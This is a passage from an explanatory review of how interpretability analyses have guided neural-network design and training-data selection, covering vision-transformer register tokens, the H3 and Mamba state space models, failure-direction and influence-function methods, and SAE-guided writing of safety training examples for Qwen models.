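The survey *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objects that such pictures need subjective interpretation, usually by the people who invented the method. The lower error shows that the new design was better, but not that reduced aliasing was the reason. Blurring the first layer's output before sampling it every 4 pixels would have tested the diagnosis, because it would have removed the aliasing without keeping more detail. Trial and error also helped, since widening the three middle layers, which no picture had suggested, lowered the first-guess error by another 0.9 points, to 37.5%.

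### Register tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each one as a token, a vector that the network updates layer by layer. Attention lets every token draw information from the others, and one extra token collects a summary of the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), by Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, investigated why DINOv2, an image model that learns without labels, did badly with LOST, an algorithm that locates objects using a model's internal features. DINOv2 was excellent at most other tasks, and the older DINO had worked well with LOST.

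Darcet and colleagues found that 2.37% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 had a norm (vector length) above 150, while most were below 100. These outliers were mainly in plain background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. A linear probe could recover an ordinary patch's position 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8%. Yet a single outlier token was enough to identify the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy, against 17.1% for an ordinary patch. They inferred that the network was using redundant patches to store information about the whole image, and losing local detail as a result.

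They added blank tokens, called registers, for this purpose and discarded them at the output. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation. The outliers disappeared from the patches, and on one standard set of photographs LOST located objects correctly in 55.4% of cases, up from 35.3%. With DeiT-III, a model trained on labelled images, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 27.1%. With OpenCLIP, which learns from captions, the outliers also disappeared, but accuracy fell from 38.8% to 37.1%.

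This is a much better controlled test than the AlexNet redesign, because Darcet and colleagues trained the same models with and without registers. They varied the number from 0 to 16 and found that one was enough to remove the visible artefacts. A single register was sufficient for identifying aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for outliers in the same comparison, so it seems to have taken over their role. The component wasn't new, since a 2020 paper on machine translation had already added memory tokens to a transformer, but the explanation gave a reason to try them on images.

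Later work moved the outliers without retraining. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced them to a few neurons. In one layer of OpenCLIP, fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at outlier positions. The researchers added a blank token to the input, copied each such neuron's highest activation into it, and set that neuron to zero everywhere else. This moved the outliers to the new token, while intervening on random neurons had little effect.

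| DINOv2, large version | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score | Objects located |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3% | 48.2 | 32.2% |
| Trained registers | 86.7% | 49.1 | 56.2% |
| One untrained register | 86.3% | 49.1 | 53.8% |

The first and last rows use the same trained weights, so chance differences between training runs can't explain the gain of 21.6 points in locating objects. This is strong evidence that the outliers caused the failure. But the outliers still have to exist somewhere in the network. When Jiang and colleagues zeroed the neurons without moving their activations elsewhere, OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%.

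The small gain in classification probably has another cause. The untrained register didn't produce it, and Jiang and colleagues note that the model with trained registers came from a separate training run. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) compared four sizes of DINOv2 and found gains of 0.50, 0.38, 0.68 and 0.39 points, from the smallest model to the largest. They found no outlier artefacts in the two smallest models, so removing artefacts can't explain the gains in those two.

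Their reproduction also found outliers in some small models from other families, so size alone doesn't explain them. In PVT, a transformer that processes an image at successively lower resolutions, a probe recovered the outliers' positions perfectly, the opposite of what Darcet and colleagues had found in DINOv2. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that what causes the outliers is still unclear.

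Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the question with sparse autoencoders in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, but their results have not helped much and are too weak to justify a redesign. They report that outlier tokens mostly represent texture and background, while registers represent higher-level concepts. Removing the five most active register features made the network's image representations 48.17% less similar to the originals, but removing the five least active ones had nearly the same effect (47.05%), so it hardly mattered which features they removed. They also studied the small DINOv2, where Baxevanakis and colleagues found no artefacts, and labelled the top 2.37% of tokens by norm as outliers.

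### Induction heads and the H3 layer

In language models, getting from explanation to design took more steps. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Okafor" and later says "Marta" again. A transformer can predict "Okafor" even if the name never appeared in its training data. The attention unit that does this is called an induction head, and it usually relies on a head in an earlier layer. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head uses these records to find the token that followed the first "Marta", which is "Okafor", and copies it into the prediction. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that this ability accounts for most of a transformer's in-context learning, which is its ability to pick up patterns from the text it is processing.

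Attention compares every pair of tokens, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. State space models are a cheaper alternative. They read the inputs $u_i$ in order and update a memory $x_i$ by a fixed rule:

$$x_i=Ax_{i-1}+Bu_i,\qquad y_i=Cx_i+Du_i$$

These models were good at audio but lagged behind transformers on language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) looked for the reason with two artificial tasks closely related to induction heads. In the induction task, the model has to repeat whatever followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, the model sees several pairs and then the first item of one of them, and has to give the second, so after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" the right answer is 2.

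The table first compares small two-layer models on these tasks, then larger models on ordinary web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Type of layer | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
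| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the two older designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, lacked two abilities: remembering what followed a particular token, and comparing tokens across the sequence. Their new layer, H3, has a part for each. It derives three signals $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the input and computes

$$Q\odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K)\odot V\big)$$

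where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. In the recall example, the shift component holds the previous token, "a", when the model reaches "2". The first multiplication then lets "2" through to the diagonal component, which keeps it in memory. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication releases it.

Here the diagnosis clearly preceded the design and shaped its parts, although Fu and colleagues also drew on linear attention, an older and less compute-intensive approximation to attention. The last column shows that the redesigned layer greatly improved a model without attention but made very little difference in a model with even a little attention. Gated State Spaces failed both tests, but adding two attention layers brought its perplexity to within 0.2 of the H3 version.

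### The recall problem that the tests missed

A year later, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found in *Zoology* that recall was still the main weakness of such models. They trained 17 language models and compared attention with H3 and other designs built from convolutions, which combine tokens at fixed distances, and gating, which multiplies signals together. To locate the difference, they separated the recall tokens in their test text from the rest. A recall token completes a two-token phrase that appeared earlier in the passage but was rare in training, such as the second "Okafor". Only 6.4% of the tokens were recall tokens.

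With $\Delta_R$ as the difference in average loss on recall tokens and $\Delta$ as the difference on all tokens, the share of the gap due to recall is

$$\frac{0.064\,\Delta_R}{\Delta}$$

The 357-million-parameter H3 model had a loss of 1.57 on recall tokens and 2.34 overall, compared with 0.69 and 2.25 for attention. Recall therefore explains about $0.064\times0.88/0.09\approx63\%$ of the overall gap, close to the published 65.8%, which uses unrounded losses. Across models, recall explained 82% of the gap on average. The share ranged from about 40% for a model with convolutions but no gating to 100% for some of the gated models.

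H3 had been almost perfect on the artificial recall task, yet its perplexity on real recall tokens was 4.81, compared with 1.98 for attention. Two other designs, Hyena and RWKV, scored about 3.8, which was better than H3 but still much worse than attention. Arora and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the artificial task, which used a tiny vocabulary and contained only one question, always at the end. Real text requires many recalls at varying distances. When they built a test with many questions and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, two-layer gated convolutions needed a width at least equal to the sequence length to exceed 90% accuracy. Attention solved it with a width of 64 at every sequence length they tried, up to 512.

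The inferred fault was that a convolution's filter is the same for every input, whereas the distance back to the first "Marta" changes from text to text. As a remedy, Arora and colleagues added three attention layers to a simple gated convolutional model and varied which tokens could use them. These are the perplexities at about 360 million parameters:

| Model | Recall tokens | Other tokens | All tokens |
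|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutions only | 5.98 | 11.52 | 11.01 |
| Attention for random tokens | 6.17 | 13.62 | 12.94 |
| Attention for tokens seen earlier in the text | 2.35 | 10.50 | 9.54 |
| Attention for all tokens in those three layers | 1.95 | 8.91 | 8.59 |
| Standard transformer | 1.98 | 10.62 | 9.44 |

The comparison with random tokens is the kind of control that the AlexNet study lacked. It keeps the extra layers and changes only where they apply, and the improvement disappears. The control may exaggerate the difference between targeted and random placement, because random placement did worse than adding no attention at all. In a smaller model, random placement helped somewhat, but much less than targeted placement.

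But the best hybrid let every token use attention, regardless of the diagnosis, with less than 1% more computation at this text length. Fu and colleagues had already built hybrids of that kind, so *Zoology* mostly explained why an existing fix worked and showed how a version needing less computation could keep much of the benefit on long texts. Its 82% figure also came from sorting errors, without looking inside any model, so much of the credit belongs to behavioural analysis.

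### How far interpretability shaped Mamba

Mamba is a state space model that appeared in the same month as *Zoology*, so the 82% finding can't have guided its design. Its main innovation is selection, which lets the memory update depend on the current token. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, control the update with a step size $\Delta_t$. In the simplest case, with one memory value $h$, $A=-1$ and $B=1$, their formulas reduce to

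$$h_t=e^{-\Delta_t}h_{t-1}+\left(1-e^{-\Delta_t}\right)x_t$$

A step size $\Delta_t$ near zero makes the model skip the token and keep its memory unchanged, while a large one replaces the memory with the token. Earlier state space models mostly used the same step size for every token, so they couldn't keep a name in memory and skip the filler after it. Mamba computes $\Delta_t$, $B$ and $C$ from the token itself.

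Gu and Dao write that they built on "intuition based on important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads". Selective copying adapts an older benchmark for recurrent networks and requires a model to reproduce certain tokens while ignoring the irrelevant ones between them. Only the induction task comes from interpretability, specifically from work by Olsson and colleagues, whom Gu and Dao cite. Gu and Dao also argue more generally that a model with a small memory has to choose what to keep, and they took the formula for $\Delta_t$ from the gates of older recurrent networks. Some earlier models had already let $\Delta$ vary. Interpretability provided a useful example of what fixed updates cannot do, but Gu and Dao could have reached selection without it.

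The 3-billion-parameter Mamba matched transformers twice its size. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, since Mamba also merges two kinds of layer into one and differs from a transformer in nearly every other part.

### Does analysis drive architecture?

Many AI researchers doubt that such analysis matters much. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that search and learning, which are general methods that exploit more computation, eventually beat designs based on human understanding. On this view, developers should train larger models or try many designs automatically. Orgad and colleagues agree that researchers currently improve architectures mostly by trial and error, but they call this inefficient and think interpretability could narrow down which changes are worth trying.

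Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford University, defends the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) by listing successes that include the AlexNet redesign, H3 and register tokens. He also denies that changes based on analysis must be highly customised. His example is how transformers represent word order. Researchers found limitations in the original scheme, which encoded each token's absolute position, and developed alternatives that helped models handle much longer texts. He argues that scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough.

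Registers support this reply well. A blank token contains no human knowledge about images. Scaling also made the outlier problem worse, since only the three largest of the six DINOv2 sizes in the original study had outliers. Scale didn't remove the recall problem either. In *Zoology*, a transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on recall tokens, while a Hyena model twenty times larger had 3.43.

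Potts is less convincing when he says that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He counts informal analysis and heuristic experiments, so his definition is broad enough to include the trial and error that sceptics recommend. It also includes sorting errors by type, one of the easier methods that feature-level explanations need to outperform.

A comparison with architecture search is also missing. Zeiler and Fergus might well have found the same improvement by trying a few filter widths and strides, without looking at any visualizations. Registers would have been harder to find by automated search, which covers only the options its designers include, and a search over widths and depths doesn't include blank tokens. Analysis seems most useful when it adds an option that nobody was considering.

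Citations suggest that such changes are uncommon. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that interpretability papers are cited mostly for ideas rather than for changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Counting citations misses some successes, because Zeiler and Fergus, like Darcet and colleagues, published their analysis and redesign in the same paper and didn't need to cite outside interpretability work. Counting can also overstate influence. Mamba's citation of the induction-head research looks like evidence that the research shaped its design, but it reflects only part of the argument for selection.

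## Collecting new examples where explanations locate failures

A developer can change a network's training data without changing its design. An explanation helps with this if it describes the network's errors well enough for someone to collect more examples like them. This is easy with the Waterbirds dataset because its designers deliberately introduced the fault and labelled every background, so the developer knows to collect more images of waterbirds on land. Most image collections have no labels for background, lighting or pose, so the developer first has to find out what the errors have in common.

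New training examples can be found without explaining the network's failures. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018) describes a loop that generates synthetic images and adds those the network misclassifies to the training set. Images collected because of an explanation should help more than images found this way. They should also help more than the same number of randomly chosen images, since extra data often helps whatever it contains.

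### Finding a failure direction

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, automated the whole route from errors to new data. They start with a trained classifier and some held-out images, and note which images of each class the classifier gets wrong. They then pass the images through CLIP, a separate network that turns both pictures and sentences into vectors in one shared space. For each class, a linear support vector machine (SVM) finds the flat boundary that best separates the successes from the failures. An image with vector $z$ gets the score

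$$h(z)=w\cdot z+b$$

which is positive if the image resembles the successes and negative if it resembles the failures. The failure direction is $-w$, the direction in CLIP's space that leads towards harder images.

The next step puts this direction into words. Jain and colleagues take a plain caption for the class, such as "a photo of a cat", and many longer ones that add a colour or a setting. If $r$ is the vector for the plain caption and $c$ the vector for a longer one, then

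$$\hat c=\frac{c-r}{\|c-r\|}$$

isolates what the extra words contribute. The caption with the lowest score describes the failures. For cats in CIFAR-10, it described a white cat on grass. The developer can then search a pool of unused images for those with the lowest scores, or give the caption to an image generator, and retrain.

Using the classifier's own activations instead of CLIP's did not work. The classifier had fitted its training images perfectly, including the rare ones, and an SVM trained on its activations predicted that it would get every training image right. A failure direction therefore describes how another network represents the misclassified images, rather than the computation that produced the errors.

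To test the method on a known fault, Jain and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones. Their training set had four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those that the SVM flagged as likely errors. Ranking images by the classifier's confidence picked out these groups less reliably. The SVM's accuracy on held-out images also rose with the strength of the planted correlation between age and gender, so a developer can use that accuracy to judge whether a class has a consistent failure.

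The simplest remedy was to double the weight of the flagged training images. For comparison, the researchers also doubled the weight of every image that really belonged to a rare group:

| Training | Young men | Old women | Young women | Old men | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.8% | 54.2% | 91.5% | 90.4% | 79.5% |
| Double weight on flagged images | 59.0% | 56.8% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 79.6% |
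| Double weight on the true rare groups | 60.0% | 56.9% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 79.7% |

The SVM did almost as well as perfect knowledge of the groups, so a better diagnosis could have added about one point at most. Yet a gap of more than 30 points barely narrowed. The remedy limited the improvement, probably because the network already fitted nearly all of its training images, so counting some of them twice made little difference.

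### Additions of equal size

New images might do more. Jain and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes form twenty broad ones such as aquatic mammals. From the training images of each broad class they removed 75% of one kind, such as beavers. The SVM's top caption named the missing kind in 80% of the broad classes. They then added 100 images per broad class from a reserve, choosing them in three ways:

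| Images added | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Random | 71.2% |
| Chosen by the classifier's confidence | 71.6% |
| Chosen by the SVM | 72.0% |

Two-thirds of the improvement came from having more images of any sort. Choosing images with the SVM raised accuracy by 0.8 points more than choosing at random, and by 0.4 points more than choosing by confidence, which doesn't require explaining the network. However, the aim was to help the rare kinds, and the SVM's choices improved accuracy on those the most over five runs. The rare kinds make up a fifth of the test images, so an overall advantage of 0.8 points would mean about 4 points on the rare kinds if accuracy on the other images stayed the same.

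The reserve made the task easier than usual. Each broad class started with about 850 training images, only 50 of them of the rare kind. If the reserve kept the original balance, it held another 200 rare images. A random selection of 100 images from it would then include about 20 rare ones, while a perfect selection would include 100. Few developers have a reserve like that. Images missing from a training set are usually missing from the reserve too, because both come from the same source.

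On CIFAR-10, where nobody had labelled the hard groups, new images selected with the SVM again improved results on hard images more than those selected at random or by confidence. But the researchers defined the hard images as those that CLIP placed closest to the failure caption. Because CLIP was also used to select the new images, a group labelled by people would have been a more independent test.

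Careful targeting seems to matter most when few examples can be selected. On Waterbirds, selecting images by feature coverage in *Mind the Tail* outperformed the other methods with a tenth of the images but not with half.

### Several failures in one class

A single direction per class can capture only the most prominent failure. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, allow for several by assuming that each image belongs to one of a number of hidden groups. Each group has its own typical CLIP vectors $z$, true labels $y$ and predictions $\hat y$. The method looks for the groups that make the observed data most likely, by maximising

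$$\sum_i \log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ means that the image belongs to group $j$. A large $\gamma$ favours groups whose members share the same kind of error, and a small one favours groups whose members look alike. Domino then describes each group with the phrase whose vector best matches the group's average, after subtracting the average for the class.

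Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known problem groups. Domino, a method for finding such groups, outperformed earlier methods by 12 percentage points but still found the planted groups in only 36% of cases. It was most useful for groups that were rare or had many wrong labels. In natural images, its precision on these groups was about double that of the next-best method.

It did worse on groups where the classifier failed because of a shortcut. On these groups, a behavioural baseline that used no features and sorted images only by their true and predicted labels beat it. The classifier's own activations were also much more competitive on these groups than elsewhere, which makes sense because a network that relies on a shortcut has to represent it.

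People collecting new examples for a group also need a description they can act on. When Jain and colleagues ran Domino on their face dataset, its top captions for one group included "a photo of carole lombard" and "a photo of tina turner". These captions reveal that the group is female, but they would be a poor guide to which new photos to collect. More generally, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024) argue in *PRIME* that methods that find clusters first and describe them afterwards often produce poor descriptions and incoherent groups.

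### Features and concepts behind the errors

A different approach starts from individual features. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) take features from a network trained to withstand small deliberate distortions, because people can recognise such a network's features more easily. For each class, their method, Barlow, selects the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the classifier fails. It then fits a shallow decision tree, which splits the images into clusters by whether a feature's value exceeds a threshold.

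For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of the purses in ImageNet. Among purses that only weakly activated a feature that responds to buckles, the error rate was 41.8%, and these purses accounted for 64% of all the errors on purses. These figures imply that they made up 47% of the purses and that the error rate on the rest was about 21%. So if new data made the network as good at purses without buckles as at the others, its error rate on purses would fall from 30.9% to about 21%, and about two-thirds of the errors would remain. The developer can work this out before collecting any photographs.

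Singla and colleagues distinguish two reasons for such a pattern and suggest a different remedy for each. A dog's collar has nothing to do with its breed, so if a network needs the collar to recognise a Rhodesian ridgeback, they suggest adding images of ridgebacks without collars. A buckle is part of a purse, but the network gives it too much weight, so they suggest masking the buckles in existing training images. A developer who knew only which photographs the network got wrong would have no reason to consider masking. A person still has to decide which kind of failure it is, and Singla and colleagues leave testing the remedies to the developer.

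The tree shows only that weak buckle features and errors go together. Purses without buckles may also be softer, or photographed from odd angles. A stronger test would compare the network's output on the same purse with and without a buckle. Gupta and Narayanan describe a measure of this kind, the causal concept effect:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x\mid do(c=1))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x\mid do(c=0))\big]$$

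Here $do(c=1)$ means that the researcher adds the concept $c$ to the image, and $do(c=0)$ means that the researcher removes it. Image generators make such edits much easier. In *Reinforcing Pre-trained Models Using Counterfactual Images*, Li, Togo and colleagues (2024) alter image captions, generate new pictures from them and test the classifier on those pictures. They then fine-tune the classifier on the same pictures and report that this strengthens it even when the set is small.

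*Explanation-based Data Augmentation for Image Classification* (Wickramanayake, Lee and Hsu, 2021) uses explanations to choose new training images from the web. It starts with a young black tern that a network mistook for a white-breasted nuthatch. Young terns have white heads, and only 5 of the 30 black terns in the training set were young. The explanation for this mistake listed a white breast, a white belly and a long beak. The paper's method, BRACE, looks for black terns with these misleading features, so that the network can learn that terns may have them too.

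The number of new images for a class $c$ is the size of the class multiplied by its error rate. BRACE ranks each candidate image $x$ by

$$\sum_{\bar c}\cos(v_x,v_c)\,e^{P(\bar c\mid x)}\,\Delta(S_{c\to\bar c},x)$$

where $\bar c$ is a class that the network confuses with $c$. The cosine is high if the image's feature vector $v_x$ resembles the class average $v_c$, which helps to exclude irrelevant search results. The exponential is high if the network is likely to mistake the image for $\bar c$. Only the last factor, $\Delta$, uses the explanation: it measures how well the image matches $S_{c\to\bar c}$, the set of concepts behind earlier confusions of $c$ with $\bar c$.

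| Training data | 200 bird species | 37 bird families | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.5% | 82.6% | 76.1% |
| SnapMix: blends of existing images | 87.1% | 86.3% | 77.5% |
| Metaset: filtered and relabelled web images | 86.8% | 89.3% | 73.1% |
| BRACE | 87.7% | 90.0% | 78.3% |

BRACE did best on all three datasets. On the bird species dataset, it needed far fewer new images than the rival methods that searched the web. By its rule, an error rate of about 14.5% on 3,994 training images means adding roughly 580 images per round, while Metaset added 18,000 and another method added 106,000. On Tiny ImageNet, Metaset's extra images lowered accuracy.

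The explanation does not account for all of BRACE's gains. SnapMix, which collects no new images, came within 0.6 points of BRACE on the bird species. In the family dataset, where the researchers had removed whole species from the training set, Metaset gained 6.7 points and BRACE gained 7.4. The first two factors in BRACE's formula depend only on the network's feature vectors and predictions, and they already favour typical-looking birds that the network misclassifies. Comparing the full formula with one that omits $\Delta$ would isolate the explanation's contribution.

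### When more examples are the wrong request

A model can have a high error rate on a group of images because the group's labels are wrong. Eyuboglu and colleagues gave some groups label error rates of up to 30% in their test cases. Suppose a developer mistakes such a group for a rare one and orders another thousand images from the same labellers. At a 30% error rate, about 300 of the new labels will be wrong. Domino's output, a set of images and a phrase, looks the same whether a group is rare or mislabelled, so someone has to check the labels against the images before ordering more.

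Some images are hard to recognise. Jain and colleagues added noise to 10% of the ImageNet training images and to half of the test images. Accuracy was 48.9% on the whole test set and 43.0% on its noisy images, and the failure directions captured the noise. The researchers expected no benefit from adding or upweighting noisy images, because these were neither a rare type nor the result of a shortcut. That seems too pessimistic. Noise was five times as common in the test set as in the training set, so more noisy training images might well have helped. More training cannot help, though, if the noise has destroyed the details that identify an object.

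Training on generated images can help with hard cases but lower overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Jain and colleagues generated 100 images per class and retrained the network's last layer on these and the original data. Images generated from the failure captions helped the hard group more than generic ones did, but overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 78.4% with generic images and to 77.8% with targeted ones. The drop with generic images suggests that the generator's images differ from real photographs in ways that affect the network, and targeting roughly doubled the drop. *A Survey on Data Augmentation in Large Model Era* (2024) reports a similar limit for ALIA, which edits training images according to written descriptions. On a bird dataset, ALIA beat every alternative except adding real photographs.

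Crude synthetic changes can still be useful. Zhao, Xu and colleagues, in *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models*, studied a network that outlines lost cargo on roads and noticed that it often missed objects in shadow. They drew shadows across the cargo in the training images and fine-tuned the network. Its score for cargo, which measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one, rose from 50.6% to 53.1%, and a second network's rose from 57.4% to 58.6%. However, the first network's score for the road rose by 7.8 points, much more than its score for cargo, which the shadows were meant to improve. Fine-tuning with an unrelated alteration, such as random colour changes, would have shown how much of the improvement came from the shadows.

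Improving performance on one group can also reduce it on another. On the face dataset, doubling the weight of the true rare groups raised the score for young men by 3.2 points and lowered it for old men by the same amount. For this reason, Orgad and colleagues want researchers to show that an intervention has a targeted effect without degrading other abilities. BRACE limits this effect by giving each class a weight of $1/\big(|D_c|(1+r_c)\big)$ during fine-tuning, where $|D_c|$ is the original number of images in the class and $r_c$ is its error rate. A class that receives many new images therefore doesn't dominate training.

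### Influence functions

A developer can also trace a failure back to particular training examples without describing it. An influence function estimates how a network's performance would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less, and it does so without retraining. Let $\theta$ be the trained weights, $\ell(z)$ the loss on example $z$, and $f$ any measure of performance. Adding a small extra weight to the loss on $z$ changes performance at the rate

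$$\Psi(z)=-\nabla_\theta f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell(z)$ is the direction in which the extra weight moves $\theta$, and $\nabla_\theta f$ converts that movement into a change in performance. Removing one of $n$ examples is like giving it an extra weight of $-1/n$, so the predicted change is $-\Psi(z)/n$.

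Suppose a model consists of a single number $\theta$, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$. The best fit is the average, 4. If the true value is 2, performance can be $f=-\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2$, which is now $-2$. Here $H=1$, and the formula gives these predictions:

| Example removed | Predicted change in $f$ | Actual change after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +3 | +2 |
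| 1 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

The sizes are wrong because the formula treats a large change as a tiny one. But the signs correctly mark 10 as harmful and 1 as helpful, and a reliable ranking is enough for choosing data. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Koh and Liang used influence functions to find mislabelled examples and improve accuracy, so the method can help when collecting more data backfires.

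*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to robots that learn by copying demonstrations. A robot's policy is the network that chooses its actions. The training loss measures how closely the policy copies the demonstrations, but a low loss doesn't guarantee that the robot will finish the task, which is what the developer wants. Some demonstrations in the training set make the robot perform worse, even though all of them show the task being completed successfully.

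Agia and colleagues therefore let the trained robot attempt the task several times and score each attempt $\tau$ with $R(\tau)=1$ for success and $-1$ for failure. The performance measure is the expected score $J$. Its gradient seems to require a model of the robot's surroundings, but the way the surroundings respond to an action does not depend on $\theta$, so that part drops out:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\Big]$$

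Here $\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a'$ in situation $s'$. Putting this into the influence formula gives the value of a demonstration $\xi$ with $T$ steps:

$$\Psi(\xi)=\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

where $\Psi_a$ is the influence of one demonstrated action on the probability of one action that the robot took. A demonstration scores well if it made the actions in successful attempts more likely, or those in failed attempts less likely.

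CUPID ranks the demonstrations by this score, and developers can use the ranking to remove the worst or to choose the best from a new batch. The result with less than a third of the data came from RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark, and Agia and colleagues report similar gains on real robots. The benefit is clearest when demonstrations vary in quality, so developers may not be able to cut nearly as much from a uniformly good dataset. Agia and colleagues also found that intuitive measures of quality sometimes did worse than random choice, which is a good reason to compare any selection method with a random selection of the same size.

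The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Training large networks rarely reaches such a point, and computing $H$ exactly would take too much computation, so CUPID uses an approximation. CUPID also scores each demonstration separately, although the value of one depends on which others remain. Two nearly identical demonstrations of a difficult grasp may both score highly even though the robot needs only one of them.

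### What a named feature adds

If the examples already exist, influence functions can often identify which ones help or harm the model without a description of the failure. CUPID uses influence functions and can remove demonstrations that teach a robot a misleading correlation, even if no one knows what the correlation is. It also estimates how demonstrations affect the robot's performance, whereas a failure direction shows only what the errors have in common.

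But an influence function can score only examples that somebody has already collected, whereas a photographer can use a phrase such as "white cats on grass" to decide what to photograph next. The same phrase may also help improve more than one network. Jain and colleagues found that failure captions from a ResNet-18 picked out hard images for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer almost as well as captions made for those networks. New images collected from such captions should therefore still help after the developer replaces the network. The result also suggests that the captions mostly reflect gaps in the dataset, and that a developer could often find those gaps without examining the particular network.

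A description also lets people judge whether a request for new examples is feasible. Jain and colleagues applied their method to a network that looks for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Among images without effusion, the SVM mostly flagged those taken from front to back (AP images). These made up 38% of the images without effusion but 55% of the network's errors on them, which implies an error rate of about 18%, twice that for back-to-front images. The obvious request is for more AP images of patients without effusion, but AP images of healthy lungs may be hard to find. The clearer back-to-front view requires a patient who is well enough to stand, so hospitals tend to take AP images of the sickest patients. A developer who knows this can ask a hospital to take some specially, or give more weight to the few that exist.

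## Choosing data and training signals from a language model's internal features

The methods for choosing which photographs to collect mostly use a second network, such as CLIP, to describe a classifier's errors. With language models, researchers more often read the activations of the model they want to improve. These models learn a huge range of concepts during pretraining on ordinary text. Developers then fine-tune them, in a much shorter stage, on chosen examples of how to respond to requests. If an SAE finds a concept in the model that no fine-tuning example activates, it may be worth adding examples that do.

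In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this on Qwen, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They are on the team that develops Qwen, and they released SAEs for seven of its models. They wrote new examples for missing features, and they also used SAE features to change the training objective and to generate bad outputs for a model to learn from.

### Writing examples for missing features

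A model should refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones that only sound dangerous. People build safety datasets from broad categories of harm. The Qwen team suspected that these datasets leave out many rarer kinds of unsafe behaviour, so a model trained on them learns to refuse only the kinds it has seen. To find the gaps, they used an SAE with about 65,000 features for layer 30 of Qwen3-8B.

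They ran a sample of WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless requests, through the model and recorded which features activated. Let $h_{i,f}$ be 1 if feature $f$ activates on any token of example $i$, and 0 otherwise. Many features have nothing to do with safety, so they used another language model to score each feature's relevance to safety training from a short description. Features that scored above a threshold form the target set $T$. A target is missing if $h_{i,f}=0$ for every example in the sample.

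For each missing feature, a language model turned the description into new requests, then wrote a refusal for each harmful request and a helpful answer for each harmless one. A request can match the description without activating the feature, so the Qwen team kept only those that did activate it. They measured the result by feature coverage, the share of targets that at least one example in a dataset $D$ activates:

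$$\mathrm{Cov}(D)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{f\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[\,h_{i,f}=1 \text{ for some } i\in D\,\big]$$

With 1,000 target features, a dataset that activates 900 of them has a coverage of 0.9, whether it activates each one once or a hundred times. Unlike an influence function, coverage also doesn't estimate how much an example would change the model's performance.

The feature-driven examples reached 99.74% coverage, far more than the same number of natural examples or of synthetic safety examples written without target features. The procedure writes examples for the targets and discards those that miss, so this coverage shows that it worked as intended but not that it helps. The figure also leaves out any concept for which the SAE has no feature, and rare concepts are the most likely to lack one. Another SAE trained on the same model might produce a somewhat different list of gaps.

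### Fewer refusals of harmless requests

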